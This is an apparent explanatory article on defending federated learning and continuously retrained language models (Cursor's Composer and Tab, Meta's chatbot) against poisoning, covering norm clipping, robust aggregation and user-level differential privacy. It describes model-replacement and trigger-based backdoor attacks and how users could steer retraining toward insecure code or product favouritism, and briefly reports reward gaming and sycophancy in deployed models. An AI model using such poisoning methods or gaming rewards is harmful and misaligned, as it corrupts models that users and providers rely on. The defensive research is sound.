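# Robust aggregation from federated learning as a defence for models that learn from their users

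## Federated learning and the poisoning problem

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many separate owners. Companies normally gather training data in one place first, but in federated learning the data stays on the phones, or with the hospitals or banks, that hold it. The model is a large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them in small steps to improve the model's predictions. Each participant, or client, works out how the parameters should change to fit its own data and sends that change, called an update, to a central server, which merges the updates into one.

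McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" and set out the basic algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and had phones in mind. What people type on a phone is private and sometimes includes passwords, but it is much closer to the way people write messages than Wikipedia is. Nobody has to label it either, because the model learns to predict the next word and the person goes on to type it.

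Google has since used the method for next-word prediction and emoji suggestion in Gboard, its Android keyboard, and Apple has used it for personalised speech recognition in Siri (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). Groups of hospitals use it to train models on medical records, and groups of banks use it to train fraud detectors. The Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021, *Back to the Drawing Board*).

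*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes cross-device federations, such as the phones running a keyboard app, from cross-silo federations, such as a group of hospitals. Cross-device federations are very large. Gboard alone has about a billion installations. Typically only 50 to 5,000 devices take part in each round of training, and most never take part at all. For one Japanese-language Gboard model, Google ran 3,000 rounds of 6,500 devices over 38 days. Some 35.5 million devices were available in that time, and 8.5 million contributed, each taking part a little over twice on average.

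Avent and colleagues put the size of a cross-silo federation at 2 to 100 organisations, nearly all of which join every round. One hostile participant may have a great deal of influence among twenty banks but none among a billion phones. However, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, banks and hospitals sign contracts with each other and have professionals who maintain their software, which makes a hostile participant less likely.

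### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, repeats a short cycle hundreds or thousands of times.

1. The server picks n clients from those available. A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, charging and on wi-fi.
2. The server sends them the current parameters, written θ(t), where t counts the rounds.
3. Each client k trains the model on its own data for a few passes and arrives at slightly different parameters. It subtracts θ(t) from them and returns the difference, u_k. This is a vector, a list with one number for every parameter in the model.
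4. The server averages the n updates and moves the shared model by the result:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η · (1/n) · Σ u_k

The server's learning rate η sets how much of the average the server applies. With η = 1, it applies the full average.

McMahan and colleagues let the clients train for a while before reporting back because a phone uploads slowly but has computing power to spare. In their experiments, this cut communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. Their version also weights each client by the amount of data it holds. The formula above weights all clients equally, which simplifies the arithmetic and changes nothing important in what follows.

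The server receives updates but not the data behind them, so it cannot check whether an update came from real training. In Google's older deployments, it could not see individual updates either. Daly and colleagues describe a cryptographic protocol, secure aggregation, that limited what the server could observe of any one client's contribution. These arrangements protect the privacy of honest and dishonest users alike.

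### Why the average is fragile

Suppose six clients take part in a round of training for a model with a single parameter. Five are honest and send updates of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. The sixth is hostile and sends −20, so the six updates sum to −15 and average −2.5. With η = 1, the parameter falls by 2.5 instead of rising by 1.0, even though every honest client sent a positive update.

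The attacker could have set the average to any other value, as Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) prove in two lines in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. With n clients, an attacker who knows the other updates can make the average exactly U by sending n·U minus their sum. Here that is 6 × (−2.5) − 5.0 = −20. To push the average up to 7, the attacker would send 37. The same method works on every parameter of a large model at once. It also works on any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is above zero, so weighting clients by their data does not help.

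Adding more clients does not protect the average on its own either. If the attacker sends −20 in a round with 6,499 honest clients who each send 1.0, the average only falls to about 0.997. But averaging sets no limit on the size of an update, so the attacker can send −22,749 instead and bring the average back to −2.5.

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) turned this into a working attack that does not require knowing the other clients' updates. The aim was to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs and leaves the model's ordinary performance intact. Training a backdoored model on one client and submitting it normally failed, because averaging cancelled most of the contribution and the rest soon faded from the shared model. So the attacker multiplies its update by n/η before sending it. To replace the shared model with a model X, it submits (n/η)·(X − θ(t)).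 The server multiplies by η/n, the factors cancel, and the new shared model is X plus whatever the honest clients contributed. The attack needs only one client and one round, and it works best late in training because the honest updates are then small and largely offset each other.

The most direct remedies change how updates are combined. Norm clipping scales down any update that exceeds a fixed length, while other methods replace the average with a statistic that extreme values affect less, such as the median.

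### What attackers want and what they can touch

In an untargeted attack, the attacker just wants the model to work badly. Shejwalkar and colleagues think companies have the most reason to fear this kind of attack, partly because it is hard to notice. If a rival lowers a model's accuracy from 85% to about 80%, the provider doesn't know the model could have reached 85% and will probably assume 80% is the best it can do.

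A targeted attack aims for errors on particular inputs and leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. A backdoor ties the errors to a trigger. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign carries certain stickers. The trigger can also be a feature the input already has, as in the image classifier Avent and colleagues describe, which labels every green car a bird. Checking overall accuracy will not reveal a backdoor, because the attacker has taken care to preserve that accuracy. Some attacks are hard to classify, such as one that ruins the model for everyone except a small group of clients.

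Attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. In model poisoning, the attacker has taken over the client's software and can send any vector, such as the −20 above. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, and the client's unmodified software computes the update as usual. A simple version is label flipping. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, the attacker labels every 0 as a 9, every 1 as an 8, and so on.

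Data poisoning is weaker than writing the gradient directly, because there are gradients that no data can produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y). Its gradient (the direction and rate at which the output changes as an input changes) is always 0 or 1 with respect to either input, whatever the data. An attacker who can only choose the data is therefore limited to those two values, while one who writes the gradient by hand can enter a million.

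Model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with updates directly, is stronger than data poisoning but more expensive. The attacker has to buy phones at about $25 each and break into their operating systems, or rent a network of hacked ones, and then hide the tampering from security software. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore put a realistic share of hostile clients at up to 0.01% for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. For Gboard, that is still up to 100,000 phones for model poisoning and a million for data poisoning. Much of the earlier literature assumed that attackers held at least 25% of clients, which would be 250 million phones or more.

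Daly and colleagues describe Google's newest system, in which phones upload encrypted training data once and the server side then computes the updates inside trusted execution environments. This hardware keeps its contents secret from its own operator and can prove which program it is running. Google built the system to strengthen privacy guarantees and to take work off the phones. As a side effect, a hacked phone can tamper only with its data, because phones no longer send updates.

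### Byzantine clients

Most of the theory assumes that some clients are Byzantine, meaning they may send the server any vector. In Blanchard and colleagues' version, these clients also know the server's aggregation rule (the function that combines the updates) and every honest client's update, and they can plan together. A client can be Byzantine without malice, for example because of a stalled process or a faulty machine, since the definition concerns only what the server might receive.

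The name "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), a paper on computer systems with unreliable parts. It describes generals who must reach a common decision although some of them may be traitors. Lamport used a story because he had noticed that problems attract more attention when they come with one. He first made the generals Albanian, thinking Albania was so closed that no reader would take offence, but made them Byzantine after a colleague suggested that there were Albanians elsewhere.

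Some authors use "Byzantine attack" only for attempts to wreck the model. Here, "Byzantine" describes what a client is able to send, whatever its purpose.

A defence that holds against Byzantine clients also holds against data poisoners, because a Byzantine client could directly send any update that a data poisoner can cause. But such a defence may guard against far more than it needs to. Avent and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that a rule designed only for data poisoning might do better.

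### How much damage attackers do in practice

By the proof above, a single hostile client is enough to ruin plain averaging. But Shejwalkar and colleagues tested it with a realistic share of attackers and a server that picks clients at random, and concluded that it is highly robust. When 0.1% of clients poisoned their data, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% in handwritten character recognition and by a tenth of a percentage point on shopping records.

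Model poisoning did more damage. With only 0.01% of clients hostile, accuracy fell to 73.4% on the handwriting task and from 85.4% to 76.4% on the shopping records. "Highly robust" is a fair description of the first pair of results, but a generous one for losses of nine or ten points from so few clients. These attacks were also untargeted, so the results provide little evidence about backdoors, which are meant to leave accuracy unchanged.

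Random selection explains part of the gap between the proof and the tests, since the proof requires a hostile client in the round and most clients are seldom chosen. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, consider a federation of 100 clients with ten drawn each round. To be 99% sure of having at least four clients in a round, an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100. A single client's chance of being drawn five rounds in a row is one in 100,000. When Chen and colleagues re-ran well-known attacks under conditions like these, several that had looked dependable became erratic or damaged the model's ordinary performance enough to be noticed.

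Perhaps for this reason, industry has been slow to adopt defences. Chen and colleagues compare 14 federated-learning platforms and find that 11 offer no protection against poisoning.

### Models that keep learning from their users

A chatbot or coding assistant can keep learning after its release. The company that runs it, the provider, collects conversations, ratings and accepted suggestions and periodically retrains the model on them. Federated learning already does this on a small scale. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) describes an Apple model that decides which app should handle a request, such as playing music, when the user has not named one. In simulations, further training on about 504,000 fresh data points improved the model's accuracy by close to 2% compared with the version that had stopped learning.

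Large language models are too big for federated learning. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that federated systems could reliably train only models with millions of parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. They also note that these models depend heavily on user data, such as the instructions people type, which developers use to shape a model's behaviour after its initial training. Providers therefore generally collect user interactions on their own servers and train there.

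Each account's interactions pull the parameters in some direction. Although users don't send that provider update vectors, it could compute this pull and treat it as the account's update. Ordinary training roughly averages these updates. A user who wants to manipulate the model, for example to make it favour a product or write insecure code in response to a trigger, is in the position of the sixth client, but can only use prompts and ratings. The other users want different things from the model, so their updates won't agree as closely as those of the five clients, which were within 0.2 of each other. Any rule that looks for outliers will therefore flag some of these users too.

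How well would defences built for federated learning protect a deployed model that its provider keeps retraining on users' interactions, and how does a user account differ from a federated learning client in ways that would weaken those defences?

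## Turning a deployed model's user interactions into per-user updates

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, already retrains a deployed model on its users' behaviour, sometimes several times a day. The model, Composer, is a coding agent that reads the relevant files, runs commands and edits code to complete tasks a programmer describes. Cursor trains it with reinforcement learning, giving each output a numerical score, the reward, and changing the parameters to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

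### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how one cycle works.

1. Cursor puts the current version of the model into service and collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with it.
2. It converts those interactions into rewards.
3. It calculates how all the model's parameters should change in light of the rewards, and changes them.
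4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, in case the changes have made the model worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Speed matters because this training method assumes that the model being trained produced the scored outputs, so each change to the model makes the existing data slightly out of date.

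In live tests on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are modest gains, and Cursor published no error margins. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy even with fresh data, and they need large batches to make progress. A defence that discarded much of the data from honest users could easily lose more than the two or three per cent that the retraining gained.

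Cursor had already used the method on Tab, a smaller model that predicts a programmer's next edit and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

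0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least that high. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and saw far fewer bad ones.

In 2025, Cursor called its approach to training Tab unusual because most providers used fixed datasets or paid raters and released a new model every few months. Other companies have since started to learn from their users, though not necessarily as often. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train on interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, unless users opted out, with business and enterprise customers exempt. GitHub says the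 data include suggestions that users accepted or modified and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had already trained on Microsoft employees' interactions and reports higher acceptance rates in several languages, but gives no figures. Cursor says in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that it and SpaceXAI trained that model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' exchanges with coding agents.

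### Ratings, reward models and preference tuning

Tab's users accept or reject every suggestion they see, so Cursor can turn each reaction directly into a reward. Chatbot users rarely react, and on Meta's chatbot they attach a heart to only about 0.1% of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a reward model, a separate model that predicts ratings. The reward model can score any reply, including those no user has seen.

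Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, each made up of a conversation, the chatbot's reply and a label for whether the user gave it a heart. They chose the examples so that 10% had hearts, which made a reply with a heart about a hundred times as likely to enter the dataset as a reply without one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the label from the text. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chatbot against three reward models: this one for hearts, and two for helpfulness and safety that were trained on expert annotations. They weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts.

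In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, from 1 per thousand replies to about 1.1, and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28%, to about 1.28. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions at random but calculated the error margins as if every prompt came from a different person, which makes the margins too narrow. The 9.7% result only just passed the usual test of significance, so it is less certain than it looks. The 28% result is much more certain. Helpfulness scores fell by 16% with the 0.3 weight and by 4% with the 0.1 weight. The version with the highest weight had also started saying goodbye too much, since users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. This happened without hostile users, as did similar gaming of rewards by Composer and the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o in 2025.

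Meta's system is one form of preference tuning, which covers any method that makes well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. Many systems learn from comparisons instead of single ratings. Meta's helpfulness model, for instance, learned from pairs of replies in which an annotator had picked the better one. It gives each reply a score r such that the probability of someone preferring reply A to reply B is

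1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean that people should prefer A half the time, and a lead of 2 for A means that they should prefer it about 88% of the time. Some methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the pairs. The best known is direct preference optimisation.

A provider can also learn from what users write. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the message that follows a reply, which often contains a complaint or a correction. The method compares the model's original reply with the one it would have written had it seen that message, and trains the model towards the second. On real conversations, this improved instruction-following without ratings or a reward model.

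Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, go further with a code-completion model at Tencent Cloud. They wait until a programmer has finished working at a given spot, then train the model to produce the code that remains there. This raised the share of suggestions that users accepted from 25.7% to 35.7%. Dong and colleagues treat the final code as the right answer because professional programmers are responsible for the outcome, but a hostile user doesn't take on that responsibility. Such a user also has more control here than on Meta's chatbot, because people who edit code write the text that the model will learn to reproduce, whereas people who rate replies can only reward text it has already produced. Another language model shortens and tidies the code before training, but it is told to leave the logic alone, so that step would not remove a deliberately insecure line.

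### One update per account

Whichever signal a provider uses, it can sort the interactions by account and work out how each account's data would change the model. Tab's training method shows this most simply. For interaction i, let s be the code the user was working on, a the suggestion that the model made and R the reward. That interaction pulls the parameters θ by R · ∇log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move θ to raise it. A positive reward makes the suggestion more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If account k has m_k interactions in the batch, its update is their average:

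u_k = (1/m_k) · Σ R_i · ∇log π(a_i | s_i)

Ordinary training averages over all M interactions without looking at who produced them. The result is the same as a weighted average of the accounts' updates:

Σ (m_k / M) · u_k

This is federated averaging, with each participant weighted by the amount of data it holds. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) treats federated averaging and the central pooling of data as special cases of one general problem. The two methods give the same model after a single training step, and differ only when clients take several steps on their own data before reporting back.

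A provider could therefore copy the federated design inside its own data centre. It would randomly sample the accounts that had used the current version, compute one update per account, scale down any update above a fixed length, set aside the suspicious ones and combine the rest. It could then test and release the new version as Cursor does now.

The weights m_k / M matter because people use these products so unevenly. According to Cursor, the most active 10% of its users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens. If training drew on interactions in the same proportions, the average user in that group would have about 17 times the influence of the average user outside it. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the median user generates about 700 lines of code a week with Cursor, while the top 1% generate 30,000 to 40,000. Cursor may not sample its training data in proportion to usage, but without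 some correction, a user could gain influence over the model just by using it a lot.

Weighting all accounts equally would close that route, but it would also waste much of what the model could learn from the heaviest users' data and favour anyone who spread their activity over many accounts.

Cursor's two posts, GitHub's notices and Meta's description of its dataset do not mention any limit on how much one account can contribute to training. The companies may have such limits and keep them private, since attackers could use a published limit to work out how many accounts they need.

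### Where to apply the limit

A provider could limit an account's influence when collecting ratings, training the reward model, computing gradients, or merging separately trained copies of the model.

Limiting the number of ratings per account is the easiest defence, since the provider only has to count them. If Meta had accepted at most 20 hearts per account, no account could have supplied more than 0.02% of the 100,000 hearts in its dataset. But a few ratings can still have a large effect. In Tab's simplified reward, one acceptance cancels three rejections, so a bad suggestion earns a positive reward once more than a quarter of the people who see it accept it. An attacker would need a huge number of accounts to achieve this for a common line of code, but a handful might be enough for a suggestion that appears only alongside one obscure library. Taking the median of several ratings would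 help, but a chatbot's reply usually has only one reader.

The reward model allows a stronger guarantee. A provider could split its accounts into eleven groups, train a reward model on each, and score every reply with the median of the eleven predictions. Even if an attacker with accounts in five groups completely corrupts those five models, the median will still fall between the lowest and highest scores from the other six. Training would take about as much compute as before, since each model trains on only an eleventh of the data, but scoring would take eleven times as much. In Meta's case, each model would also learn from about 9,000 hearts instead of 100,000, so its predictions would be worse.

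The guarantee fails if the attacker has accounts in most of the groups, which is easy with a few dozen accounts and random assignment. It also covers only the scores. Training still pushes the main model towards whatever scores well, including mistakes that all the honest reward models share, such as Meta's goodbyes. Han and colleagues left adversarial examples in the data for their heart-predicting model and relied on the safety reward model to compensate. That may work against users who reward harmful replies, but not against users who reward replies that favour one brand of shoes, because those replies aren't unsafe.

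Limiting gradients is the closest match to the defences in the federated learning literature, which take one vector per participant. If the provider caps each account's update at length C and averages over n accounts, no account can contribute more than C/n to the average in that round. This suits a system like Tab, where a user's reaction feeds directly into the main model's gradient. It does not suit the main model in a system like Meta's, where the chatbot learns from hearts predicted by a reward model, so its gradients don't belong to any particular user. The provider would have to apply the limit while training the reward model.

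An update with a small norm can still do damage, for example by installing a backdoor in a part of the model that honest users' data hardly affect. The Adam optimizer, which Cursor uses to train Composer 2 according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), can make this worse because it divides each parameter's change by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been. A tiny gradient on a parameter that no other user's update changes can therefore become a full-sized step, even after the provider has capped the update's norm.

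Keeping a separate gradient for each account also takes a lot of storage. A normal training run processes many users' data together and keeps only the sum of the gradients. Composer 2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, and Cursor's reinforcement learning changes all of them. At two bytes per parameter, one account's update would take up about 2 terabytes, and updates from 10,000 accounts about 21 petabytes.

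If the provider only wants to cap and average the updates, it can avoid storing every user's update by computing them one at a time, capping each, adding it to a running total and discarding it. User-level differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person, needs the same procedure. The main drawback is speed, because the hardware can no longer fill a batch with short conversations from different people.

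Rules that compare updates with each other need all of them at once. The provider could shrink each update to a few thousand numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between updates. It could also compute one update per hundred accounts, but one hostile account could then use up the whole group's allowance.

Finally, the provider could train a separate copy of the model on each group of accounts for many steps, then subtract the starting parameters to get a difference, or delta, for each group. It would then merge the deltas, much as a server does in federated averaging. Unlike limiting gradients, this lets the provider cap the total change after Adam's rescaling and run its usual tests on each copy before merging. These tests could expose damage to ordinary performance, but they would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger the provider did not know.

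Separate copies take the most computation. Meta needed 256 Nvidia H100 processors for one to two days to train one version of its chatbot, or 6,000 to 12,000 processor-hours. Eleven full runs would need 68,000 to 135,000 processor-hours. Shorter runs would save money but give each copy less to learn from, and Cursor's remark about large batches suggests that a copy trained on one account's data would learn mostly noise.

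Storage is less of a problem. The change to Composer 2 from one training step to the next compresses to a few gigabytes, although the change over many steps would presumably be larger. As Yang and colleagues describe, federated systems for language models often train only an adapter, a small set of additional parameters, which would ease both problems.

For a provider with a reward model, capping ratings and splitting the reward model by account probably give the most protection for what they cost. Where users' reactions train the main model directly, only the limits on gradients or deltas bound how far one account can move it. A provider might reasonably start by applying those limits to groups of accounts.

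### How an account differs from a client

The provider computes every update itself, so a user cannot send a vector like the −20 that ruined the average of six clients. An attacker must instead find prompts, ratings or edits that lead the provider to compute an update with the effect they want.

The provider can also read the data, which a federated server cannot. If it finds a strange update, it can look up the conversations that caused it, check whether other accounts sent the same prompts, and see how old the user's account is. Because a cycle contains billions of tokens, software would have to do nearly all of this reading.

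Because the provider has kept the data, it can retrain the model without a suspicious account's data and compare the results. Cursor's cycle is short enough to make this practical for a few accounts, but not for all of them. The comparison becomes less reliable the further back it goes. If an account influenced Monday's release, Tuesday's users were reacting to a model that the account had already altered. Removing the account's own data leaves those reactions in place, and the provider cannot know how people would have reacted to a model it never released.

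A federated server usually picks its clients at random, but users of a deployed model decide how much they take part. An attacker who uses the model every day could appear in every batch unless the provider samples accounts. An opt-out like GitHub's removes only people who do not want to contribute, so it would not exclude an attacker.

Most accounts also contribute very little feedback. At Meta's average rate of one heart per thousand replies, a user who receives a hundred replies has less than a one in ten chance of leaving a heart. A phone in a federation may hold weeks of typing, but an update computed from a few chatbot ratings is mostly noise, so two honest users with the same wishes may produce updates that point in quite different directions. This makes it hard to tell from one round whether an unusual update comes from an attacker or from an ordinary user who rated an unusual conversation.

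## Limiting how much any one user can change

Norm clipping sets a maximum length τ for every update and shrinks any update that exceeds it. The length, or norm, of an update u is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖u‖. The server replaces each update with

u · min(1, τ/‖u‖)

and then averages as usual. With τ = 2, an update of length 5 shrinks to 40% of its size but keeps its direction, and an update of length 1.5 passes through unchanged.

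In the earlier round of six clients, the honest updates ran from 0.8 to 1.2, and the hostile client's −20 lowered the average to −2.5. With a limit of 1.2, the honest updates are unchanged and −20 becomes −1.2. The sum is 5.0 − 1.2 = 3.8 and the average is about 0.63, so the parameter moves in the right direction, though less far than it would with the honest updates alone. Sending a more extreme number would not help the attacker, because −20 million also becomes −1.2.

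### What the limit guarantees

Suppose m of the n users in a round are hostile, know everyone else's updates and plan together. After clipping, none of their updates is longer than τ. Their sum is therefore no longer than mτ, which it reaches only if they all push the same way at full length. The server multiplies the sum by η/n, so the hostile users can move the model by at most

η · τ · m/n

compared with a round in which they send all-zero updates. Compared with a round in which they send honest updates, the most they can change is 2ητm/n, because an honest update could have had length τ in exactly the opposite direction.

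With η = 1, the six clients give an example of each case. If the sixth client would otherwise have sent 0, the average without the attack is 0.83, and the attack lowers it by 0.2, which is 1.2/6. If it would have honestly sent 1.2, the average without the attack is 1.03, and the attack lowers it by 0.4.

This bound holds even without an honest majority, unlike the guarantees of robust rules such as the median. It assumes that the server weights users equally; otherwise, the hostile users' share of the total weight replaces m/n. It also covers only one round, and shifts can add up over many rounds.

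Tightening the limit helps only up to a point. At τ = 0.5, the server clips all six updates and the average is 0.33, compared with 0.42 if the sixth client sends 0. The attacker lowers the average by only 0.08, but the honest clients' progress has halved. Once every update is over the limit, lowering the limit further has the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

The bound is also less reassuring in a large model, because honest updates partly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 accounts each contribute an update of length τ, and most of each update is noise in an unrelated direction. The noise averages to a length of about τ/√10,000 = τ/100. If 100 of the accounts are hostile and push in the same direction, they also contribute 100τ/10,000 = τ/100. So one per cent of the accounts can match the noise from all the others, and only changes that honest users push for in common will outweigh them.

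### Choosing a limit and capping data

A server could drop updates that exceed the length limit instead of shrinking them. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, point out that an attacker who knows the limit will stay under it, so the choice makes no difference to a capable attacker. But dropping long updates would prevent honest users who send them from influencing the model at all.

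A fixed limit also becomes looser as training goes on, because honest updates usually get shorter. FLAME, one of 17 defences that Zhang and colleagues benchmarked, uses the median length of the updates as its limit. For the six clients, that gives a limit of 1.05 and an average of 0.625, almost the same as before, and nobody has to guess τ. Attackers with fewer than half of the updates cannot push this limit outside the range of honest lengths. Centered clipping measures each update's distance from the previous round's result instead of from zero.

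*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and trains a separate model to choose limits for individual parameters during training. On four language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 5.4%. The privacy guarantee covers single training examples, not everything one user contributed, but the result suggests that crude limits cause some of the accuracy loss from clipping.

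A server can also defend against data poisoning by capping how much data each user contributes. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that an update computed from mislabelled data gets longer and more harmful as the amount of mislabelled data grows. Their strongest data-poisoning attacks on plain averaging gave each hostile client 20,000 to 50,000 examples, while an honest client held about 20 characters in one dataset and 50 photographs in another. On those two datasets, even with plain averaging, the attacks did negligible damage when hostile clients made up at most 1% of the total and held no more than 1,000 times as much data as the average honest client.

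Unlike a federated server, a provider counts the interactions itself, so it could enforce such a cap exactly. It could also clip the sum of an account's gradients instead of their average, so that even an account with 10,000 interactions could contribute no more than τ, the same limit that applies to every other account.

### Adding noise: user-level differential privacy

After clipping, no account can change the sum of the updates by more than τ. If the server then adds random noise of a size comparable to τ, anyone looking at the result will struggle to tell whether a particular account took part. User-level differential privacy makes this precise. In the form that Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) use in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, a training procedure M is (ε, δ) private if

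Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

for any set O of possible outcomes and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one user's contributions. A small ε means that no single user changes the odds of any outcome by much, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

Differential privacy is meant to protect secrets, but it also limits sabotage. Let O be the set of models that suggest a certain insecure line of code, and suppose training would produce such a model with probability 1 in 10,000 without interference. At ε = 1, one hostile account can raise that probability to at most about 2.7 in 10,000, plus δ.

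The protection weakens quickly for groups. By a formula in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), a guarantee of (ε, δ) for one user becomes

(kε, δ · (1 − e^(kε)) / (1 − e^ε))

for k users. Five hostile accounts could therefore raise the 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%, and for ten accounts the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. At ε = 0.1, ten accounts could do no more than one account could at ε = 1, and the bound would hold out until about 92 accounts.

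The same reasoning can certify individual predictions. If δ is ignored, k hostile users cannot change a classifier's answer when its confidence in that answer is more than e^(2kε) times its confidence in the runner-up. With confidences of 90% and 5%, the answer is safe from one hostile user at ε = 1 and from 14 at ε = 0.1. These confidences are averages over all the models that the noisy training might have produced, so a provider that trains only once would not know them. Each further round of training on the same accounts also weakens the guarantee, which is a problem for a provider that retrains several times a day.

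### What privacy costs in accuracy

Noise strong enough to give a meaningful ε also obscures what the model learns from honest users. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* tested the model-replacement attack against the clipping and noise used for user-level privacy. The backdoor still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a single round (50 of 1,000). Tighter clipping and more noise stopped it, but also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

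Much less noise can still help against backdoors, though it gives no meaningful privacy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) compared defences against three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments. With clipping alone, the backdoors worked 60% to 70% of the time. Adding a little noise reduced two of them to 57% and 55%. When each client added noise to its own update, with ε = 1.7, the three backdoors worked between 43% and 55% of the time. In another test, the same method with ε = 3 left the model only 62% accurate on its main task, significantly worse than clipping with or without a little noise.

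Certification also lowers accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested CRFL, a defence that clips the model's parameters and adds noise so that it can certify predictions. Without any attack, CRFL reached 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, while plain averaging and ordinary clipping both reached 86.6%.

For language models, *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025) reports that the loss of quality varies greatly with the training method. Training all the parameters gave the best balance between privacy and quality, ahead of methods that use less compute by training only a small add-on.

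### Privacy when learning from ratings

Zhang, Lei and colleagues apply user-level privacy to a reward model trained on comparisons between pairs of replies. A standard way to hide someone's ratings is to flip some of them at random. For a single rating at ε = 1, the true answer is kept with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%. If a user gives 100 ratings, each one can use only a hundredth of ε, and the true answer is kept with probability 50.25%, which is almost a coin toss. The bound on the reward model's error is then more than ten times larger than with one rating per user, although the provider has a hundred times as much data.

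They also prove a limit on how well any private method can do. With n users, m ratings per user and d features in the reward model, the error in the worst case is at least of the order of

d/√(nm) + √d/(√m · n · ε)

The d/√(nm) part is the ordinary error from having a finite number of ratings, and the rest is the error added by privacy. With 10,000 users, 4,096 features and ε = 1, the privacy error is about 6,400 times smaller than the ordinary error, so the limit allows user-level privacy with almost no added error. Existing methods have not yet reached this limit. The one Zhang, Lei and colleagues propose averages each user's gradients, removes outliers and adds noise in proportion to how much the remaining users differ. Its bound is d times larger than the privacy part of the limit, or about two-thirds of the ordinary error for the same numbers. In experiments on summarisation and on generating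 text with a given sentiment, it beat other methods with user-level privacy.

The theory assumes a reward model that is linear in fixed features. Its guarantee protects only the ratings and treats the prompts and replies as public. In a deployed chatbot, users write the prompts, and the guarantee would not cover a hostile user who could choose prompts that give their ratings more influence.

### Simple limits against costly rules

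The best evidence for clipping is the 2021 study by Shejwalkar and colleagues. They simulated federations with thousands of clients, of which up to 10% were hostile, and focused on hostile shares between 0.01% and 1%. They also designed stronger attacks than earlier researchers had used. In their model-poisoning attack, the attacker trains the shared model to do worse, then scales the resulting update to the server's length limit, which the attacker is assumed to know.

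With plain averaging, the introduction to their paper gives these accuracies:

| Task | Clients (per round) | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% hostile | Model poisoning, 0.01% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 34,000 (50) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 1,000 (25) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 5,000 (25) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

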